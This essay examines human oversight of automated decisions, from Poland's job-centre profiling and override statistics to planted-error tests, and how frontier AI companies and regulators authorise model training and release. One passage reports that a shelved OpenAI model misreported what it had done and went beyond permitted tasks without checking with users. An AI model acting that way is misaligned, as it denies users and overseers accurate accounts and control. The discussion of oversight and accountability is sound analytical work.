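Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres scored every unemployed person who registered with them. The government kept the questions and the scoring rules secret. A news site published the leaked questionnaire, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won a court case to obtain the algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used this material to reconstruct the system in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*.

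The software added up points for 24 answers, each worth between 0 and 8, and a higher total supposedly meant the person was harder to employ. Every woman got one point automatically. A total above 22 put someone in the second of three profiles, and a total above 59 put them in the third.

The profile largely determined what help a person could get. People in the second profile could apply for training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. Those in the third had no right to any of these, and job centres rarely ran the special programmes intended for them. Roughly 300,000 to 400,000 people a year were in this position. They still got free health insurance without having to look for work. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* puts 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

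Clerks formally had the final say, because they could accept or refuse the profile that the software calculated. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Some clerks had the final say only on paper because, according to the EDPS, their local managers feared scrutiny from higher authorities and so discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

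The clerks accepted 99% of the profiles, but it is hard to read this as confidence in the system. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said that the system should change. Clerks may still have thought that individual profiles were right, since an office can find an accurate score useless.

The override rate may also have missed some of the clerks' influence. Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, but that some adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations. They may not have needed an override to do this, because clerks entered interview answers by choosing from a list. Registering mainly to get health insurance scored 4 points, while wanting job offers scored none. If a person had 62 points with the health insurance answer, choosing the job offers answer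 instead would lower the total to 58 and move them from the third profile to the second, with no override in the statistics.

Other institutions eventually stopped the system. Poland's audit office found that it could lead to discrimination, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system used. The government withdrew it in 2019.

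### Questions for an auditor

The EDPS paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the system's output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, lists more specific controls. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and not a test of legal compliance, but auditors elsewhere can use much of it. The table turns the two documents into questions and adds some evidence that an auditor could look for.

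| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person refuse? | A task description that mentions overriding, and a working control for it | Refusing needs a manager's permission but approving doesn't |
| Do they have time and evidence? | A maximum caseload per shift, no other duties during reviews, and access to the file behind the recommendation | The caseload has grown but the number of reviewers hasn't |
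| What happens to people who refuse? | Protection from reprisal, and the later appraisals of staff who refused | Staff describe refusals as something to avoid |
| Does a refusal change the outcome? | A sample of refusals, followed to the final result | A manager reverses them, or the system repeats the recommendation until someone accepts it |

An auditor shouldn't accept a written policy as the answer to any of these questions. To answer the last one, for instance, she could pick ten refused suspensions and check whether the tenants got their money on the next payment date. If nobody has refused a suspension, she can enter an invented case in a test copy of the system and refuse that.

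The checklist also recommends that operators have the authority to pause the whole system if they suspect a general fault. For decisions with serious effects on people, it recommends that more than one person review each case independently and that the organisation record how often the reviewers disagree. Two reviewers who have never disagreed in a thousand difficult cases are probably not working independently.

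### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Many organisations would start with the override rate, because it is easy to count. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *d* the share of the wrong ones that reviewers reject. If reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, the override rate is *e* × *d*. Two councils with very different values of *e* and *d* can therefore have the same override rate.

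| | Council A | Council B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations that officers reject | 90% | 9% |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong suspensions that go through, per 10,000 cases | 10 | 910 |

Nobody can tell from the override rate alone whether a council has good software and careful officers or poor software and officers who approve nearly everything.

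The EDPS illustrates this problem with VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of further domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have trusted a good tool, or they may have stopped making their own judgements.

A low rate of changes doesn't show that reviewers have little effect. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the official who chooses an algorithm to serve a social goal from the caseworker who reviews its recommendations. They prove that an official who ignores what caseworkers will do can choose the wrong algorithm, even if caseworkers are allowed to change only a small fraction of cases. In an experiment on a standard dataset, they also found that a few changes can have a significant impact.

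An auditor should check which cases reviewers change as well as how many. Suppose an algorithm selects 250 women and 250 men from 10,000 job seekers for training. If caseworkers replace 50 of the women with 50 men, they change only 100 cases, or 1%, but the women's share of the places falls from 50% to 40%.

A high override rate is not a better target either. It could mean that reviewers are alert, that they reject good recommendations, or that the software is bad. The EDPS advises organisations not to deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

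### Approval rates for coding agents

Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, can ask a user for permission before it runs a command on their computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The 97% figure is ambiguous in the same way as the Polish one, because most of the commands were probably safe. The difference between the rates for commands and plans is more informative. Claude Code users are clearly willing to refuse the agent something. They may read a plan more carefully because it arrives once, at a natural pause, whereas permission requests keep interrupting the work. But people also reject plans because they want something different, which isn't a safety judgement, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

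Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most of the requests with an automated check, and outsiders have not had a chance to verify them. It also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on guessing how many ordinary commands were dangerous.

### Planted errors

In that experiment, 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a specially built environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about.

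Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw one planted command, so these rates come from different people and don't show whether individuals refused less as they tired. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful with files they cared about. Even so, a refusal rate this low is strong evidence that a permission request can give someone formal authority without producing much scrutiny.

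Planted errors have a longer history in airport security. A technique called threat image projection adds a fictional weapon or bomb to an X-ray image of a bag at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn at once whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions, because people become less vigilant when real errors are rare. The checklist adds that a test must not affect the public or make the reviewers' work worse. For example, if a benefits officer approves a planted suspension, the system has to intercept it before a tenant loses any money.

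A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If officers catch 30 out of 50, their detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. If another team catches 35 out of 50, its interval is about 56% to 81%, so the auditor can't tell whether that team is better. To estimate a detection rate of around 60% to within 5 percentage points, an organisation would need about 370 planted errors.

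A detection rate can help estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose the officers also caught 12 real errors during the test. If they notice 60% of real errors too, there were about 20, and they missed about 8. The ends of the interval give a range of 5 to 14 missed errors.

Planting errors works only if they are as hard to notice as real ones. Whether an officer catches a claim from a tenant born in 1850, for example, shows very little about whether she would notice an undeclared change of address. Planted errors are also a better test of attention than of courage. An officer may readily reject an invented case but still approve a real one that her manager has asked about twice.

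Sometimes a technical fault tests a reviewer's authority by accident. From 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. If the score was very high, the county investigated by default, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to override it. A fault then caused the tool to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The case is a good reason not to assume that every reviewer approves whatever a system recommends.

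### Time and unbroken approval

An auditor who has not planted errors can still learn something from ordinary records. An officer who approves 400 cases in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each (28,800 seconds ÷ 400) if she takes no breaks. That may be enough to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but not to judge whether the driver is breaking the law.

She may also divide her time unevenly, which the average wouldn't show. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly and she spends 20 seconds on each of the others, she can read at most 35 files in the shift and only glance at the remaining 365. The council would need nine officers to read every file properly.

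Time records are better evidence that a careful review was impossible than that one took place, because a screen can stay open while the officer is doing something else.

Long runs of approvals are also informative if the auditor knows roughly how often the software is wrong. Suppose an independent recheck found errors in 2% of its recommendations, and an officer has just approved 300 in a row. If errors occur independently, the chance that none of the 300 contained one is

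0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

The expected number of errors is six, so she almost certainly missed some. But if only 0.1% of recommendations were wrong, the chance of 300 correct ones in a row would be about 74%, and her record would be unremarkable. The calculation also overstates the probability that she missed errors if errors cluster, for example because of one bad batch of data in March.

### Outcomes and appeals

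Researchers have judged overrides in hiring and bail by how they turned out. Comparing overridden cases with all the rest can mislead, though, because officers tend to override unusual cases. A fairer test is to have an experienced colleague decide a random mixture of approved and overridden cases, without seeing the score or the original decision, and then compare her decisions with the originals. She may be wrong too, but the software hasn't influenced her.

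Successful appeals reveal some errors that everyone inside the organisation missed, but only those that somebody challenged. Suppose the council suspends 10,000 claims, 200 tenants appeal and 80 of them win. The council could report that 40% of appeals succeeded or that it reversed only 0.8% of suspensions, but neither figure is the error rate. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of wrongful suspensions could be anything from 0.8% to 98.8%, because nobody has checked the 9,800 unchallenged suspensions.

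Appeals reveal even less about mistakes in a person's favour, since few people appeal against money they shouldn't have received. In Poland, the law that introduced profiling gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision, although many complained through the ordinary administrative process. A low number of reversals there would have revealed very little about how often the decisions were wrong.

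The council can fill the gap by rechecking a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody appealed. These rechecks measure the review but don't replace it. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate and advises including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

### The moral crumple zone

When an error does get through, people tend to blame whoever approved it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology. The EDPS quotes Elish's line that this protection comes "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

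Elish's examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little training. They failed to recognise that the plane had stalled. Calling this pilot error overlooks that the arrangement gave them control when they were least able to use it.

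The idea of a moral crumple zone can also excuse people who deserve some blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive, but prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. The case resembles a moral crumple zone, but the driver can deserve blame along with Uber because, unlike the Air France pilots, she had a simple job and a working brake.

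The question is again whether the person could have prevented the harm. The benefits officer with 72 seconds per case often could not, however careful she was. In those cases, investigators should ask who set the caseload before asking why she clicked "confirm".

Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm the algorithms do. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval before adopting it. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency. A council that had to run a planted-error test before buying its fraud software would learn about a weak review before it affected any tenants, although officers might be more careful during a trial than a year later.

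### Linking authorisation to answerability

An approver can also be held responsible for a decision without having seen the doubts behind it. Assumptions, uncertainties and objections weaken or disappear as an analysis passes from one person or system to the next, even if each does competent work. Hill (2026) calls this "qualification attrition" in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*.

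Suppose the software firm's tests show that its score is unreliable for households with a live-in carer. An analyst at the council includes this in a 30-page report. An AI system summarises the report and mentions "some exceptions for unusual households". A manager turns the summary into a slide that gives only the overall accuracy, and the head of benefits approves the software based on the slide. The head has the authority to approve it and will have to answer for the decision, but doesn't know that the score is unreliable for households with a live-in carer.

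Hill calls the result a "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between the grounds that would justify a decision and the grounds available to the person who authorises it. Shortening a report doesn't necessarily create this gap. One sentence about carers on the slide would have closed it here, and a longer presentation might have made the point about carers easy to miss. The software can also be hard to explain, as long as the evidence about its limits reaches the head of benefits.

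To prevent these gaps, Hill proposes "authorisation with answerability" as one of four parts of good governance, along with setting boundaries, challenging interpretations and deciding how far to rely on a system. Hill treats accountability as an obligation to explain a decision to people who can question and judge it. The person who authorises a decision should therefore have access to the reasons for it beforehand. Hill's argument is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how often decisions fail in this way. An organisation could get a rough idea by asking approvers, a day after each major decision, what would have changed their minds.

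### What a decision record should contain

None of these tests works without good records. *Response to Consultation*, GOLDAi's submission to the Financial Stability Board, gives banks a useful list of what to record about an AI agent's action: who requested it, on what delegated authority, which rules and version of the policy applied, the facts considered, the outcome and any conditions, and any human intervention. An independent reviewer should be able to reconstruct the decision from the record. GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, has a commercial interest in this advice and a pending patent on a related design, but the list is sensible even for an organisation that never buys the product.

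The tests in this section need a few more items, above all what the reviewer looked at and what happened afterwards. A record of the officer's decision to keep paying the tenant with the carer might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Suspend housing benefit, proposed by the fraud software, with its version number |
| Source of the power | Housing benefit regulations, and the council's delegation to case officers |
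| Evidence on the screen | Score of 92, and a second adult at the address |
| Evidence the officer opened | The tenant's file, including the declaration of a carer in March |
| Known limits | The software is unreliable for households with a live-in carer |
| Decision and reason | Refused, because the second adult is a declared carer |
| Decided by | The officer's name and role, the time, and six minutes spent on the case |
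| What happened next | Payments continued, with no later reversal |

The officer should write the reason herself. If the software drafts it, an auditor can't tell whether she came up with the reason or only accepted the draft.

If each record took two minutes to complete, 400 would take more than 13 hours, which is longer than the shift, so the system should fill in everything except the reason. The council should ask officers for a one-sentence reason whether they approve or refuse. Asking only when they refuse would take less time, since refusals are rarer, but it would make refusing more work than approving.

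## Who may permit the training and release of frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and only a few companies build them. These companies can affect other people's safety when they train a new model, use it internally or release it to customers. In the United States, they need no licence to do any of these things. They may go ahead unless some duty prevents it, and many of the detailed limits come from rules they wrote for themselves.

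### How three companies divide the decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. Every three to six months, internal experts assess the company's models and draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who implements the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development and deployment.

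The approved report goes to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's 2023 description of the Trust as a group of five trustees who are insulated from financial interest in Anthropic and would elect a majority of its board within four years.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommend safeguards. Senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and also needs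 safeguards during development.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that reach a "critical capability level". The company may make such a model generally available only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument that the risks are acceptable.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
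| Who evaluates | Internal experts | Internal teams | Internal teams |
| Who recommends | The experts who draft the Risk Report, with comments from other staff | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and RSO, and in one situation also the board and the Trust | OpenAI leadership | A corporate governance body |
| Who can reverse the decision | Nobody named in the policy, though the board can overrule executives | The board, whose safety committee can delay a launch | Nobody named in the framework |
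| Who must be told | Board, Trust, at least 200 employees (unredacted report) and the public (redacted report) | The board's safety committee, and the public for major releases | Government authorities, as an aim, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |

At all three companies, the specialists have knowledge authority and more senior people have consequence authority. The board's power at OpenAI is the clearest check. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (2024) that the board's safety committee could delay launches. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025) adds that chief executive Sam Altman had left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, chaired it. But OpenAI did not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders couldn't judge how independent its advice was.

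The entry for OpenAI's evaluators is vague because the company changed who does this work. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups.

Anthropic's board and Trust must approve a Risk Report only if "marginal risk", the argument that a risky model adds little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, plays a major part in the case for going ahead. Requiring more approvals for such a convenient argument is sensible. But the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) interprets the policy, and so may have to judge whether the argument played a major part in a decision the RSO helped to make. The board and Trust still see the report promptly afterwards and could object.

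The policy also gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models it has publicly analysed. The RSO approves relevant deployments, but the public may learn the reasons only after the model has been in use for weeks.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, its firmest commitments to delay have depended on competitors. For example, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Anthropic argues that if only careful companies stop, careless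 ones will set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this doesn't give anyone else the right to insist on a pause.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name.

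Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Journal's report, notes that Astra was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, and less "lazy". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist when it meets an obstacle. She said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work. The tests measured the model's behaviour, but someone had to decide where to set the bar and whether the improvements could make up for missing it.

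Who made that decision isn't public. Reporter.gr attributes it only to "the company", and Jain's explanation doesn't show that she made it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation to leadership. But that framework concerns capabilities that could cause severe harm, and a model can misreport its work without having such capabilities, so OpenAI may have used a different process. The published accounts also omit the test scores, the required standard, and whether anyone argued for release.

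The case is good evidence that safety tests can affect a release at OpenAI, even the day before its annual developer conference. It is weaker evidence about who holds real authority there, because nobody outside the company knows whether the testers and the leadership disagreed. A case in which the testers objected and the leadership wanted to go ahead would be much stronger evidence.

### What outside evaluators can do

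METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies what AI models can do and what risks they pose. In 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on whether AI had begun to automate AI research.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold improvement. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement. In July Anthropic added that it would not count steady progress as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without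 AI tools.

Applying this test takes judgement, and METR's judgement differed from Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

Five days later Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based this determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the dates alone don't prove it, and Anthropic had already warned in an earlier filing that it might soon meet the threshold.

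Zinner also notes that Anthropic's 9 November assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Several of the policy's duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has met the threshold. One requires an external review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. Anthropic could therefore say that it has met the threshold as a company but doesn't yet have a model that triggers these duties. METR can publish an objection to that reading, but under the policy the RSO makes such judgement calls.

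METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this included internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. He also says METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions, though he isn't neutral. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and McCandlish accepts that its heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

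Anthropic's rules for external reviewers are strict about conflicts of interest but less strict about timing. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial stake in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice. Anthropic may send reviewers the report up to a week after it goes to the board and the Trust, by which time the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, and then asks for comments within 30 days. A review on this schedule can improve the next decision but comes too late for the current one. However, Anthropic says it will try to complete external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

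The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, also tests frontier models, sometimes before release and by agreement with the companies. If it found a serious danger, it could warn the company and advise ministers, but it is not a regulator and has no general power to block the release.

### Embedding evaluators in the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His proposals included closer outside scrutiny by independent evaluators working inside the companies, and Anthropic committed to this. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that month that Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI.

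Amodei's argument for embedded evaluators begins with a weakness in his own company's reports. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him as admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A reviewer who receives a finished report can find bad reasoning in it, but may never learn about an omitted test that an evaluator working inside the company might notice.

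NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Anthropic has offered evaluators continuing access like that of employees, including to offices, systems and internal risk assessments. They could investigate incidents and examine both the finished model and how the company trains it. They could publish their findings independently, subject to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

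The offer doesn't give evaluators the power to stop anything. An embedded evaluator who discovered the day before a release that it was unsafe could tell the leadership and perhaps the public, but could not delay the release. Publishing the finding can still strongly influence a company that cares about its customers, staff and share price, but less so if confidentiality rules delay publication until after the release. The terms should therefore specify how quickly evaluators may publish and who settles disputes about what they must leave out.

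The evaluators' independence would also depend on who pays them, who chooses them and whether the company can end their access. An evaluator who needs the company to renew a contract each year has a reason to soften criticism of it.

### Training pauses in autumn 2026

According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI announced a temporary stop in September to any training in which its most capable models use outside tools. On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January.

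*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that "we" decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation of models than Anthropic then had, and that no safety incident prompted the delay. He doesn't name the people who decided. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety progress is not satisfactory by January.

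Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because it disclosed a delay of more than a month in a stock market filing on 26 October, and a false statement in that filing would carry legal risk.

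The same post describes a second restraint. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable, though safety and security work may continue. Since one experiment can serve both purposes, someone at Anthropic will have to decide whether it is allowed during that period. An embedded evaluator with access to the research logs would be well placed to check those decisions.

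A company that imposes its own pause can also end it, because the pause rests on the same authority as the decision to train. Such pauses can still buy time for real improvements in security.

### Who outside the companies can bind them

The European Commission has the strongest power over releases. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are separate from the Act's postponed duties on human oversight. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

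The EU AI Act separates knowledge authority from consequence authority. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel can't restrict the model, but its alert can lead to an evaluation and then to a request from the Commission. The Commission doesn't approve models before release, and it has no power over whether a company sells them outside the EU.

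California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act gives these frameworks some legal force, but each company still writes its own and can revise it.

Whether a regulator can enforce a company's promise may also depend on which document contains it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's framework under the Californian law and as a public summary of the safety framework it needs under the EU's code of practice. In its announcement of 28 May, OpenAI (2026) says that its *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A regulator enforcing the *Frontier Governance Framework* may therefore be unable to enforce everything in the voluntary *Preparedness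 Framework*. Illinois has taken another approach, with a law on audits. An audit can uncover a broken promise, but a regulator would need a separate power to stop a release.

The White House accord of 29 September is not legally binding. President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Associated Press described it that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It could improve a company's own checks, but a signatory could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

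Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's November essay proposes legislation under which regulators could block commercial releases, and even internal training and deployment, if the risks were unacceptable. Embedded evaluators would assess a company's safety practices, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test its models. A public body would then have the power to stop training, deployment or release, and could draw on several independent sources of knowledge.

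Critics doubt that Anthropic has always supported such powers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a leaked draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law, apparently including states' ability to block dangerous deployments, and would make it very hard for the federal government to block them. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei now opposes broad federal preemption and presents his principles, which remain proposals, as a minimum.

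### Whether company leaders should have the last word

A chief executive can see more of the company than any evaluator can. Someone testing a model for deception may not know that the security team has just found a weakness in the servers, or that a delay would leave customers using an older, less safe model. This is a good reason for the chief executive to coordinate the decision, but a weaker reason for giving her the only vote, because she also sees the revenue forecast and it could influence her judgment.

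Leaders can also act quickly, and they should be able to switch off a model that starts attacking other companies' computers at midnight without convening a committee. An independent veto over releases would still allow this, because the company would need someone else's agreement to release a model but could stop at any time.

The argument that the chief executive should decide alone, because one person is then answerable, is harder to dismiss. The board can fire a chief executive who releases a dangerous model, and courts and journalists know whom to question. If an outside body shares the decision, it and the chief executive can blame each other. But a chief executive answers mainly to the board and the shareholders, who are not most of the people a catastrophe would harm. A public regulator that had to publish its reasons and defend them in court would answer to more of those people.

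The main argument for an independent veto is the commercial conflict of interest. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and the OECD summary describes OpenAI as preparing for a major stock market listing. An honest leader can have this conflict too. Suppose that releasing a model now rather than in a month would earn a company $100 million, and that an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, of which the company would bear a tenth. Releasing now pays for the company if the extra chance of an accident is below

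$100 million ÷ $10 billion = 1%.

If we count everyone's losses, the threshold is $100 million ÷ $100 billion, or 0.1%. The company would therefore accept ten times as much risk as it should.

That calculation leaves out what the public gains from an early release. If the model also brought other people $900 million of benefits that month, the threshold for society would rise to 1%, the same as the company's. If the public benefits were larger still, the company could be too cautious. The conflict of interest is therefore strongest when a release mainly takes customers from a competitor and does little for anyone else.

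Amodei replies to the charge of self-interest that Anthropic has often been cautious at its own expense. His examples include delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi accepts that these choices were costly, but suspects that other considerations forced some of them. But even a leader with a perfect record could retire, and the next one would inherit the same power.

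The holder of an independent veto would know less than the company, might block useful models, and would face little blame for doing so. A veto over one company would also do nothing about its rivals, which is Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. These are reasons to make the power narrow and apply it to every frontier developer. A regulator could hold a release for 30 days when an evaluator reports a specific danger, and extend the hold only by publishing reasons that the company can challenge. NASA's technical authorities have a similar temporary power. Companies would have to notify the regulator before starting internal training or deployment, since neither has a launch date that outsiders can watch.
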